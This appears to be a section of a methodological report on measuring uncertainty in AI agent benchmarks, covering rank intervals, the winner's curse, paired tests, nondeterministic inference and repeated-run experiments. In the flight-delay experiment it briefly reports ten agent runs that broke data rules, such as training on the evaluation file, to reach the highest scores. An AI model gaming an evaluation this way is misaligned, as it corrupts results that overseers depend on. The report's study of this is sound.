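Rank intervals can be unreliable if they are made by resampling the questions many times, ranking the systems each time and taking the middle 95% of the ranks. When two systems are truly tied, one will be ahead in the original data by luck, and the resamples reproduce that lead as if it were real. In simulations with ties in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), these intervals covered the true ranks only 66% of the time, while intervals from paired tests with Holm's correction covered them 98% of the time.

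The certainty of a ranking also depends on what is resampled or tested. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated each question-and-wording combination as a separate observation, the models were clearly separated. When they treated subjects as the sample, so that the ranking would extend to new subjects, the intervals overlapped and three models could have been fourth from the top. On virology alone, no models differed significantly. The first ranking was correct for that exact set of questions and prompts, but few readers care about that set in particular. Some of its differences were also too small to matter in practice, and Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether a gap exceeds a chosen margin, such as two points, rather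 than zero.

### Why the top score is usually too high

A single score, considered on its own, is as likely to be too high as too low. The highest score in a ranking is more likely to be too high, because a lucky run makes a system more likely to come first. Economists and statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Suppose ten systems all have a true success rate of 30% and answer 100 questions once each. If their marks are independent, the highest score will average about 37%. If the marks have a correlation of 0.5, it will average about 35%, since an easy set of questions raises every system's score without putting any of them ahead. In both cases, the top system's lead over the average is entirely luck.

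Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, simulated two models with true rates of 50% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The worse model won 43% of the time. The winner scored 51.5% on average, while its true rate averaged 50.3%. With true rates of 50% and 60%, this exaggeration practically disappeared because the better model nearly always won, with or without a lucky run.

Xu and colleagues correct real leaderboards by repeatedly drawing a smaller sample of tasks, ranking the models on it, and measuring how far the winner's score in the sample exceeds its score on the full set. They then scale this excess to the size of the full benchmark and subtract it from the leader's score. On 14 benchmarks for software, customer service and general language tasks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a benchmark of 50 tasks. As a check, they ranked the models on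 half of each benchmark and rescored them on the other half. The leaders' scores were off by an average of 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after.

On SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark with 500 tasks, the correction lowers the leading score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. The correction isn't exact, and in the simulation with a ten-point gap it removed about 0.2 points when there was almost nothing to remove. Still, a new record by half a point is weak evidence of improvement.

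### Publishing the marks for each question

A paired test needs each system's score on each question, but most papers publish only totals. A reader can calculate one system's lead over another from the totals, but not how often the two disagreed, and the p-value depends on both.

*Question's Gambit* (Hamidi Rad, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2026) added an opening step to an existing system called Pi-Serini. Before the agent starts its own search, this step splits the question into clues, searches for each one and gives the agent the five most promising documents. On the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy rose from 83.1% to 90.5% with GPT-5.5 and from 71.4% to 76.9% with DeepSeek-v4-pro. Hamidi Rad and colleagues write that a paired test would have been preferable, but they used an unpaired one because Pi-Serini's results for individual questions were not available.

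The paper's conclusions held, with p-values of about 0.00001 for GPT-5.5 and 0.012 for DeepSeek, both below the paper's threshold of 0.017 for testing three models. But a paired analysis would probably have put the DeepSeek result further below the threshold. The unpaired interval around its 5.5-point gain runs from about 1 to 10 points. If the correlation between the old and new marks were 0.5, a paired interval would run from about 2.5 to 8.5 points.

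The totals are enough to calculate a worst case, in which the two systems never failed on the same question and so disagreed as often as possible. For GPT-5.5, the new system alone would then be right on 140 questions and the old one alone on 79, and McNemar's test would still give p below 0.0001. For DeepSeek, the counts would be 237 and 192, and p would be about 0.03, which does not meet the corrected threshold. It is implausible that two versions of the same agent would disagree this much, but only the missing per-question marks could rule it out.

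Hamidi Rad and colleagues also ran the full GPT-5.5 configuration twice on 50 development questions and got 90% and 92%. These scores suggest that the average is fairly stable, but they don't replace the paired test, because two runs can have similar totals while answering different questions correctly.

Evaluators can publish the marks for each question with almost no extra work, since they already have them. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* comes with the raw scores of all 19 models on every item, so a reader can run a paired test on any of the 171 pairs of models, including pairs the paper doesn't cover. For a deep-search benchmark, a file with a row for each question and a column for each system would be enough.

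### What one run can settle

Single-run tables can still order some systems reliably, because the chance of a wrong order falls quickly as the gap between their true rates grows. With true rates of 50% and 30%, that chance is about 0.2% on 100 questions, even without the benefit of pairing. Very small sets can be enough when most of the differences favor one system. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a hypothetical example with 20 problems, in which a new method fixes eight of the old method's failures and breaks one of its successes, and McNemar's test gives p = 0.04.

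In the single-run results of K-BrowseComp, GPT-5.5 answered 137 of the 300 questions correctly and GLM-5.1 answered 92. An unpaired test gives a p-value below 0.001, which remains significant after correction for 45 pairs. Even if the two models had never been right on the same question, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.004. Repeating the run would measure the gap more precisely, but one run is enough to establish which model did better under that procedure, provided that no fault on the day affected one model more than the other.

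An evaluator can sort systems into tiers when neighbouring ones are too close to rank. Xu and colleagues start at the top of the table and add systems to a tier as long as all their rank intervals share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, this produces 15 tiers, with 13 of the 173 entries in the top one. On a telecoms customer-service benchmark, 114 tasks were enough to divide seven models into six tiers, with one model in the top tier.

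Tier boundaries depend on the confidence level. Xu and colleagues use 80% intervals, but at 99% the leading tier on SWE-bench Verified grows from 13 entries to 29. The last system in one tier and the first in the next may also be too close to separate. Claims about systems several tiers apart are much safer.

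## Experiments that repeat the same search questions

Several research groups have measured run noise directly by giving search agents the same questions again, in one experiment 64 times each.

### Why identical runs diverge

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software normally draws the next one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which should make every run the same.

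In practice, a model often gives different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that sending an open Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

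The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which an evaluator can't control. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same problem in current systems. Sending requests one at a time doesn't entirely solve it. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) explains that servers often store their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it, which changes how they process the rest.

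Software can force the additions into a fixed order. With that change, Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical replies, but a test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. People who run their own servers can choose these options, but people who pay for access to a company's model usually can't.

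Search agents' results also vary for reasons outside the model. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists changing web pages, tools that time out, and harnesses that retry a failed step or parse the model's request incorrectly. In their experiments, Mustahsan and colleagues marked an attempt wrong if it took more than 120 seconds, so a slow server could turn a success into a failure.

A small difference affects an agent more than a chatbot because the agent acts on it. A slightly different first query returns different pages, and the model bases its next query on what it has read.

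Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, recorded where such splits begin. A simple search agent attempted each of 200 questions ten times with each of four models. It could search only ten saved paragraphs per question. The average number of distinct action sequences across a question's ten runs ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on half of the questions, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5. In a smaller test at temperature 0, with 20 questions and five runs each, Claude and Gemini 3 Pro repeated the same sequence in every run of a question, but Llama still averaged 2.3 sequences. These attempts averaged only four or five steps. A deep-search attempt can take dozens, which gives runs far more chances to diverge.

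### Sixty-four attempts per question

Of these experiments, the one by Mustahsan and colleagues at the search company You.com had the most attempts per question. They used all 165 public validation questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants with three levels of difficulty, and 50 randomly chosen questions from FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions require agents to combine facts from several documents. Most models attempted every question 64 times.

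They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation, or ICC, a measure that psychologists and medical researchers use to check whether repeated measurements agree:

ICC = variance of question means / (variance of question means + average run variance)

These are the same two variances that add up to the variance of a single mark. The ICC is 1 for Steady, whose results never change between runs, and 0 for Erratic, which has the same 30% chance on every question. In Miller's evenly spread case, it is one third.

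The table gives the GAIA results for two models with web search. The last column is the chance that exactly one of two attempts at the same question succeeds. It equals twice the average run variance, which can be calculated from the published figures.

| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Chance that two attempts get different marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53 questions) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 16% |
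| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% |
| 2 (86 questions) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12% |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 13% |
| 3 (26 questions) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% |

On Level 3, GPT-5's result on a given question was about twice as likely to change between attempts as GPT-4o's, as the last column shows, yet Mustahsan and colleagues interpret GPT-5's higher ICC as a gain in consistency. GPT-4o's ICC was lower because it failed almost every question. Its question means therefore hardly differed, and even a little variation between runs made up 70% of a very small total variance.

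The ICC depends on the spread of question difficulty as well as on the agent. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half of a benchmark's questions and a 10% chance on the other half. Its average run variance is 0.09 and its ICC is 0.64. On a second benchmark, where it has a 90% chance on every question, the ICC is 0, even though the run variance is still 0.09 and the agent is just as repeatable on each question. Mustahsan and colleagues acknowledge that a low ICC can mean the questions are too similar in difficulty, and they recommend reporting the run variance as well. They also suggest using the ICC to choose between agents with similar accuracy, which is reasonable if both attempted the same questions. Agents with equal accuracy have the same total variance, so the one with the higher ICC must have the lower run variance.

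Accuracy can improve while the ICC falls, so their stronger advice, to trust an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC improves too, is wrong. If a developer replaced Steady with a system that had a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, the ICC would fall from 1 to 0 while the true success rate doubled. A customer might still prefer Steady for its predictability.

The FRAMES results contain a less extreme case. GPT-5 with search scored 77.3% with an ICC of 0.496, and GPT-4o with search scored 63.5% with an ICC of 0.735. Here GPT-5 really was less repeatable, with an 18% chance of different marks on two attempts at the same question, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. But its ICC was also lower because it got most questions right, which halved the variance of its question means relative to GPT-4o. This alone would have lowered the ICC from 0.735 to about 0.58.

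With only 50 questions, the standard error of GPT-5's 14-point lead is about 7.2 points in an unpaired comparison, so the evidence that the lead extends to new questions is borderline. If the two models' question averages had a correlation of 0.5, a paired comparison would reduce the standard error to about 5.3 points, and the lead would be significant. This calculation does not require the ICC to rise.

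A single run can also be useful when the ICC is low. On the 26 Level 3 questions, GPT-5's average score was almost 38 points higher than GPT-4o's. Run noise alone would give a single run's score a standard deviation of about 4 points for GPT-4o and 6 for GPT-5. One run of each would therefore nearly always have put GPT-5 ahead, even though Mustahsan and colleagues call GPT-4o's single-run results on these questions "essentially unreliable".

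An alternative measure does not use the spread of difficulty across questions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take each question's success rate p, calculate (2p − 1)², and average the results. A question scores 1 if every attempt gets the same mark and 0 if half succeed. On GAIA Level 3 this would be about 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for GPT-5, the reverse of their order by ICC. An agent that always fails also gets a perfect score, so this measure has to be reported alongside accuracy.

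### The error bars and the number of repeats

For GPT-5 on Level 3, the pooled standard error equation that Mustahsan and colleagues recommend gives 1.2 points, and so an interval of about 42% to 47%. Their variance formula gives a standard error of 7.9 points. The published interval, 28.1% to 60.4%, matches the variance formula, so the recommended equation is wrong but the error doesn't affect the results table. Anyone who used the equation would report an interval less than a sixth as wide as it should be.

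They also recommend 8 to 16 runs per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex ones, because their ICC estimates kept falling up to those numbers of runs. For GPT-4o on Level 3, the estimate was 0.428 with two runs, 0.341 with eight and 0.304 with 64. Most of this fall seems to come from the formula, though they attribute it to regression to the mean. The formula treats all the variance in the questions' average scores as differences between questions, but averages over a few runs also vary because of run noise. This would raise an ICC of 0.30 to about 0.35 at eight runs, close to their estimate of 0.341.

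The standard calculation for this type of ICC subtracts the leftover noise first, so an evaluator who uses it doesn't need 32 runs just to remove the bias. More runs would still make the estimate more precise, but having only 26 questions also seriously limits its precision.

OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research was the only system in the experiment sold specifically for deep research. It had eight attempts per question and scored 74.6% on 100 FRAMES questions and 40.0% on GAIA. Its ICCs of 0.664 and 0.621 imply that two attempts at the same question would get different marks roughly 13% of the time on FRAMES and 18% on GAIA, about the same as for the ordinary models with search.

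### How often two runs give different answers

Two runs can give different wrong answers, and comparing only whether each was marked correct misses that difference. Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) compare the answers themselves in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*. They run an agent ten times on a question and calculate the share of the 45 pairs of runs that give different answers. If seven runs at the footbridge question answered 1887 and three answered 1891, 21 pairs would differ, for a score of 0.47. The average score over all questions estimates the chance that two runs on the same question give different answers.

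In one experiment, an agent built on a large Qwen model answered 20 questions from DeepSearchQA, a benchmark of difficult search questions. The disagreement score was 0.62 and accuracy was 24%. With accuracy that low, pairs of one right and one wrong answer can't account for all the disagreement. If correct answers always match each other, at least a third of the disagreeing pairs must consist of two different wrong answers. A user would notice those differences, but they don't affect a benchmark score.

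The same experiment suggests that lowering the temperature may do little to make answers repeatable. With the model running on another company's server, the disagreement score was 0.62 at temperature 1 and 0.70 at temperature 0. With so few questions, this is very weak evidence that temperature 0 increases disagreement, but the answers were still not repeatable at that setting.

To find out where differences begin, Zhai and colleagues ran a smaller Qwen model themselves on 20 questions from another benchmark, WebWalkerQA. They divided the agent's work into writing queries, summarising the results, and updating its conclusions. They raised the temperature for one of these activities at one step and kept it at 0 everywhere else. The table shows the disagreement between final answers, averaged over the three activities.

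| Step with the raised temperature | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Second | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Third | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| All three | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Randomness in the first step alone caused almost as much disagreement as randomness in all three. This fits what Mehta saw in Llama's runs and the fact that an early difference has more steps left to affect. The results don't include a condition with temperature 0 throughout, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.32 for the third step would have occurred anyway.

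The activity had a smaller effect. Averaged over steps and temperatures, disagreement was 0.49 when the randomness was in updating conclusions, 0.45 when it was in summarising and 0.41 when it was in writing queries. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reasoning over the evidence contributes most. They may be right, but the differences are small for 20 questions, and in the first step at temperature 0.5 summarising and updating were nearly equal (0.58 and 0.59).

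The reports also differed in content from run to run. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), the average difference was 0.44 for citations and 0.76 for individual findings. Apparently the agent often used similar sources but took different facts from them. Some of the gap between the two scores could come from how they were measured, because a language model had to decide whether two findings meant the same thing, while web addresses only had to match after some cleanup.

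Zhai and colleagues then tried to make the DeepSearchQA agent more consistent. Their first change required it to write its summaries and reasoning in a fixed format, with separate fields for established facts, open questions and next searches. The second had it write several sets of queries early on and use only those that appeared in every set. (If there were none, it used the first set.)

| Version of the agent | Disagreement | Accuracy |
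|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 | 24% |
| Fixed format | 0.44 | 36% |
| Shared queries only | 0.50 | 32% |
| Both | 0.38 | 36% |

The fall from 0.62 to 0.38 is large, and every version was more consistent than the original. The combined effect lowered the average of Zhai and colleagues' three measures from 0.69 to 0.47, or by about a third. They report this as a 22% reduction, but 0.22 is the absolute fall.

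The gain in accuracy is much less certain. Ten runs of 20 questions make 200 attempts but cover only 20 questions. If the change in success rate had an assumed standard deviation of 30 points between questions, the standard error of the 12-point gain would be 6.7 points and its 95% interval would just include zero. In the WebWalkerQA experiment, accuracy ranged from 34% to 56% across the 24 conditions with no consistent relation to the amount of randomness, which suggests that these averages are unstable.

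Both experiments also kept the search results as constant as possible. The agent used a You.com search service designed to return the same results for the same query, and all the WebWalkerQA runs took place within 50 hours. The disagreement therefore came mainly from the model and the way it ran, and a less stable search tool could add to it. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) makes the same point about its own tests, where agents with perfectly repeatable tools still produced between 1.6 and 3.3 different sequences of tool calls in ten runs.

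### Eight harnesses, three runs each

Run noise partly cancels in the score for a whole benchmark, but Turali, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) show in *PANINI-DR* how much can remain. Their harness, also called PANINI-DR, divides a question into subquestions and has a separate agent check each finding. They compared it with seven other harnesses on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions, using the same open model and frozen corpus throughout. The table gives the number of correct answers in each of three runs.

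| Harness | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PANINI-DR | 110 | 107 | 110 | 109.0 |
| SLEUTH | 86 | 91 | 84 | 87.0 |
| Open Deep Search | 80 | 88 | 93 | 87.0 |
| IterResearch | 82 | 83 | 80 | 81.7 |
| HyMem | 73 | 73 | 74 | 73.3 |
| Omni-Decision | 71 | 68 | 59 | 66.0 |
| Re-TRAC | 59 | 52 | 52 | 54.3 |
| PyRAG | 41 | 48 | 43 | 44.0 |

The main results in the paper come from the first run, where SLEUTH leads Open Deep Search by six correct answers, or four percentage points. In the third run, Open Deep Search leads by nine. Over all three runs, both average exactly 87 correct answers. IterResearch also ranks above Open Deep Search in the first run, although Open Deep Search averages five more correct answers over the three runs.

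Such reversals are expected given the noise between runs. Pooling the eight harnesses gives a run-to-run standard deviation of about four answers, or 2.7 points. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points, so a four-point gap could easily arise by chance, even before accounting for the choice of questions.

The runs used saved documents, so changes in the web can't explain the variation. They also used a fixed seed (the number that determines the random draws) and, for every harness except IterResearch, a default temperature of 0. The most likely causes are the batching and caching effects on the server, which many search steps could amplify, although Turali and colleagues didn't test this.

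Larger differences persisted across runs. PANINI-DR's worst run beat the best run of any other harness by 14 answers, so one run was enough to identify the leader here. The harnesses in fifth to eighth place also kept their order in every run, and only the order of second, third and fourth place changed. However, Turali and colleagues estimate that PANINI-DR used about seven times as much computation as SLEUTH. They also had to rebuild SLEUTH and two other harnesses from published descriptions.

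HyMem scored 73, 73 and 74, but three totals are too few to establish that it is more consistent than the others. Runs with equal totals can also differ on individual questions.

*PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark of personalised tasks on live websites, also repeated its evaluation three times with two models and found standard deviations of at most 1.4 points. But each evaluation covered up to 2,524 tasks. Over that many tasks, the scores of an agent with a 50% chance of success on each one would have a standard deviation of only about one point. The agents' results on individual tasks may therefore have varied between runs. The small deviations do support comparisons between average scores, because the smallest gap in success rate between the benchmark's own method and a baseline was 8.2 points.

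*TaxoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find and organise research literature, more directly isolates the effect of searching. For each of the 12 models, the standard deviation of one main score over three runs was at most 0.43 points when the material was fixed. Scores varied more when agents had to do their own research, but the strongest and weakest systems kept their places in the ranking.

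### Using agreement between runs

Repeated runs can also help someone who has no answer key, because agreement between them is some evidence that the answer is right. In Mehta's experiment, accepting an answer only when three runs agreed raised accuracy from 74–82% with single runs to 87–88% for three of the four models, but left about 40% of the questions unanswered. The same rule raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only about one point.

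An agent can make the same mistake every time, so agreement between runs does not prove that an answer is correct. Mehta found that on 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the runs followed at most two paths and the most common answer was marked wrong. Some of those answers were correct but written differently from the answer key, such as "Kelly Osbourne" for "Kelly Lee Osbourne".

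Taking the most common of three answers, without the option of declining, gained at most two points. Voting helped much more when Turali and colleagues tried it on harder questions. They ran SLEUTH eight times at temperature 0.7, and the most common answer was right on 64.7% of questions, while the individual runs averaged 55.5%. Part of the gain probably came from ignoring blank answers, since SLEUTH had left 26 of the 150 questions unanswered in its main run. The first of the eight runs happened to score 61.3%, almost six points above the average.

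## Experiments that test whether agent rankings repeat

Three runs of eight search harnesses showed that second place can change between runs, but three runs are too few to measure how often a ranking repeats. Researchers have run larger experiments with agents that fix software, improve programs or operate a computer. Some of those rankings changed greatly on a rerun, while others hardly changed.

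### Ten runs on 500 tasks

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. In each of its 500 tasks, an agent tries to resolve a reported problem in a real software project, and automated tests check the result. They combined three open models with two harnesses, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and tested each combination at two temperatures. They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

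The best and worst of a configuration's ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. That range would tend to grow with more runs, so the standard deviation is a better guide to how much a second run might differ. The median standard deviation across configurations was 1.5 points, which means two runs of the same agent would differ by about 1.7 points on average.

None of the six combinations of model and harness varied less from run to run at temperature 0 than at the model's usual setting. Lowering the temperature did, however, change which of two models ranked higher in R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding, beat the original Qwen model by 34.4% to 23.9% at the usual temperatures but lost by 19.2% to 22.3% at temperature 0.

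Whether a ranking repeated from run to run depended heavily on the gap between the two agents' average scores. In nano-agent, the model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% and DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4%, and Devstral-2's worst run beat DeepSWE-preview's best by 29 points. In R2E-Gym, Devstral-2 averaged 34.9% and DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. One run of each would put DeepSWE-preview ahead about 41% of the time.

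Bjarnason and colleagues put the median standard deviation into the usual power formula and calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. These numbers apply to a benchmark of 500 tasks. On 100 tasks of the same kind, the standard deviation between runs would be about 3.4 points, and detecting a 2-point improvement would take about 44 runs of each agent. The calculation accounts only for variation between runs, so nine runs can show that one agent is better on these 500 tasks, but not on software tasks in general.

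Bjarnason and colleagues call single-run evaluation "methodologically unsound", which seems too strong. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the ordinary standard error of a single score is about 2.1 points. The run-to-run standard deviation is 1.5 points, so run noise makes up about half of the variance. Even averaging over unlimited reruns would only reduce the standard error to 1.5 points. The mistake is to ignore the single-run standard error, which already includes run noise, when interpreting a 2-point lead.

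Run noise made up a smaller share of the variance, about a quarter, for Devstral-2 in nano-agent. This fits with Devstral-2 having fewer tasks that it solved in some attempts but not others. Over five attempts, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so 37% had mixed results. Devstral-2 solved 76.2% at least once and 49.1% every time, so 27% had mixed results.

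### Fifty-two runs on one task

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied a single task in much more depth. The agent edits a working program to improve its predictions of whether a flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The score is the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, measured on a million flights that the agent never sees. Three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) each ran 52 times with each of two models.

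The six pairings of harness and model had average scores within 0.0095 of each other. The median standard deviation across runs of a single pairing was 0.0107, which is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest averages. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared every set of three runs from one pairing with every set of three from another pairing that used the same model. The weaker pairing had the higher average in 28% to 44% of these comparisons. They estimate that telling the harnesses apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model.

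These figures leave out the ten runs, out of 312, in which the agent broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on the file meant for evaluation. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores in the experiment. A table with one run per pairing would have had about an 18% chance of including at least one of the ten.

Another 156 runs used a larger model, GLM-5.3, in place of GLM-5.3 Flash. The average score rose by 0.0091, or 7.1 standard errors, so there is little doubt that the runs with the larger model were better on average. Yet when one run of each was compared, the smaller model still scored higher 28% of the time. The standard error of the averages shrinks as runs accumulate, but the chance of a misleading single-run comparison depends on the standard deviation of individual runs, and the gain was only 0.87 standard deviations.

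The 28–44% range applies to a single task, the equivalent of one question, and not to a whole benchmark, where good and bad luck on different questions mostly cancel. The widest gap between two harnesses on the same model was about half a standard deviation. If the better harness had that advantage on each of 100 tasks, a single run of all 100 would put the two in the wrong order less than once in a thousand times.

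A harness is unlikely to have the same advantage everywhere. The pi harness had the lowest average of the three with GLM-5.3 Flash but the highest with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, the other model. The larger model's advantage also fell from 0.87 standard deviations to 0.44 when Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the same programs on flights from a later year.

Repeated attempts were more useful for getting a good program than for ranking harnesses. Keeping the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the rules, raised the typical score by 0.0081, nearly as much as switching to the larger model did. This works because the evaluation file shows which attempt is best. Someone with three different answers to a search question usually has no comparable way to tell which is best.

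### An order that mostly held

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, found a much steadier ranking. Their agents have up to eight hours to make each of 32 scientific programs run faster without changing its results. The score is the average share of running time saved, with zero for an incorrect program. On the first version of the benchmark, eight agents attempted every task three times:

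| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4-Preview | 34.6 | 32.7 | 40.2 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27.9 | 29.3 | 32.1 | 29.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.9 | 26.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 25.4 | 22.2 | 29.1 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19.2 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.5 | 19.8 | 21.7 | 20.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 19.3 | 19.9 | 14.2 | 17.8 |
| Hy3 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 11.8 |

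The same agents came first, second and last in every round. Kendall's tau, the measure of agreement mentioned earlier, comes from counting pairs:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Eight agents form 28 pairs. Between the first and second rounds, 25 pairs kept their order and three reversed, so tau is (25 − 3) / 28, or 0.79. Between the second and third rounds, only two pairs reversed, which gives a tau of 0.86.

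Tau can be high even when the order changes a good deal among closely ranked agents. The agents in fifth to seventh place reversed their order between the first round and the second. Tau also gives every pair of agents equal weight, so adding a few very weak agents to a table would raise tau without making the order at the top any more certain.

The gaps between the agents explain most of this pattern. Across all eight agents, the pooled run-to-run standard deviation is about 2.4 points for a single agent's score, or 3.5 points for the difference between two agents. Every reversal involved two agents whose averages differed by less than three points. Hy4-Preview's six-point lead was fairly safe, but second place was less secure because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash led Grok 4.6 by only 0.3 points in the first round.

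A noise level of 2.4 points is low for only 32 tasks, partly because of the scoring method. An agent gets partial credit for a partial speedup, so its score on the same task varied by only 7 to 13 points between runs on average. With right-or-wrong marks, the standard deviation is 50 points on a task the agent gets right half the time. Most deep-search benchmarks use right-or-wrong marks, so they need more questions to be as steady.

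Liu and colleagues tested 16 agents once on each task in a revised version of the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.4%, and the next agent scored 49.2%. Paired intervals separated 64 of the 120 pairs of agents, but from third place down they did not separate any two agents ranked next to each other. Liu and colleagues say that these intervals leave out variation between runs, but intervals based on single-run results already include it.

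Reruns would probably not correct the score of Claude Opus 5.5, at the top of that table. The provider's safety system stopped three of its runs, and Liu and colleagues counted them as failures. The model scored 65.6% on the other 29 tasks. If the safety system reacted the same way each time, the overall score would be very repeatable but would still understate what the model can do without interruption.

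### Stable scores are not stable ranks

Two other experiments tested a single system repeatedly rather than repeating a whole ranking. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, five times on the same 50 tasks from OSWorld, a test in which agents operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. On 48 of the tasks, the agent earned the same score in every run, counting partial credit. It failed both of the other tasks in one of the five runs, so its overall score was 87.6% in that run and 91.6% in the other four.

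The agent averaged 91%, with a standard deviation between runs of 1.8 points. If every task had carried a 9% risk of failure, the standard deviation would have been about four points. It was smaller because the agent nearly always succeeded on most tasks and consistently fell short on a few. With a faster connection between the agent and the desktop, scores were identical on 45 of the 50 tasks.

Even so, the agent's rank could have changed a lot. Of the 56 configurations that Aggarwal and colleagues tested, 15, including this one, scored between 87.6% and 91.6%. Its best run would have tied for first among them, and its worst would have tied for last. The next-best configuration scored 81.6%, so GPT-6 Astra was in the leading group in all five runs, but the runs can't establish its place within that group.

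In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.1, a middling model they chose because they expected it to vary more. They ran it five times on 32 tasks, which paired each of 16 coding scenarios with a neutral and a rude simulated user. Its overall quality index averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.9. However, the agent passed the automatic checks every time on 15 tasks, failed every time on one, and had mixed results on the other 16. The paper attributes the variation to "a small set of unstable points", but those 16 tasks make up half of the benchmark.

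The index is steady partly because it averages the pass rate with five quality ratings from a language model. The pass rate is the part most like a deep-search score. If the tasks vary independently, the mixed results imply that the pass rate has a standard deviation of about six points between runs. An evaluator who looked only at the index could easily underestimate how much the agent's success varied.

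Rerunning the same setup also doesn't show how scores differ between setups. Podivilov and colleagues did the five runs with a copy of GLM-5.1 on their own servers. The same model scored 60.6 through an outside provider, about seven standard deviations lower.

### When the order changes with the task

Rankings can also change because different systems are good at different things. In *DeepWeb-Bench*, nine models filled in a table of 64 research answers for each of 100 tasks, with one attempt per task. The average tau between the rankings on pairs of tasks was 0.32. This is far below the 0.79 to 0.86 between rounds of Accelerate Bench, but it compares rankings on different tasks, while the Accelerate Bench figures compare reruns of a complete benchmark.

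Suppose two systems, Red and Blue, have no run noise. Red does better on 60 of 100 tasks and Blue on 40, always by the same margin. Red then wins the benchmark in every rerun, so tau between reruns is 1. But for two tasks picked at random, the better system differs almost half the time, so the average tau between tasks is only about 0.03.

More reruns would not change this, because Blue really is better on those 40 tasks. They would only show more clearly which tasks those are. The risk is that another benchmark might contain a different mix. On ten new tasks from the same population, Blue would win more tasks than Red about 17% of the time, and the two would tie about 20% of the time.

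Each model attempted each task once, so the real results reflect both specialization and luck. Luck can't be the only cause of disagreement on a test where each task score averages 64 answers, but measuring its share would require repeated runs. Tasks that were hard for one model were usually hard for others, with an average rank correlation of 0.61 between two models' scores across the tasks. The two models with the highest overall scores, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, between them had the best result on 79 of the 100 tasks.

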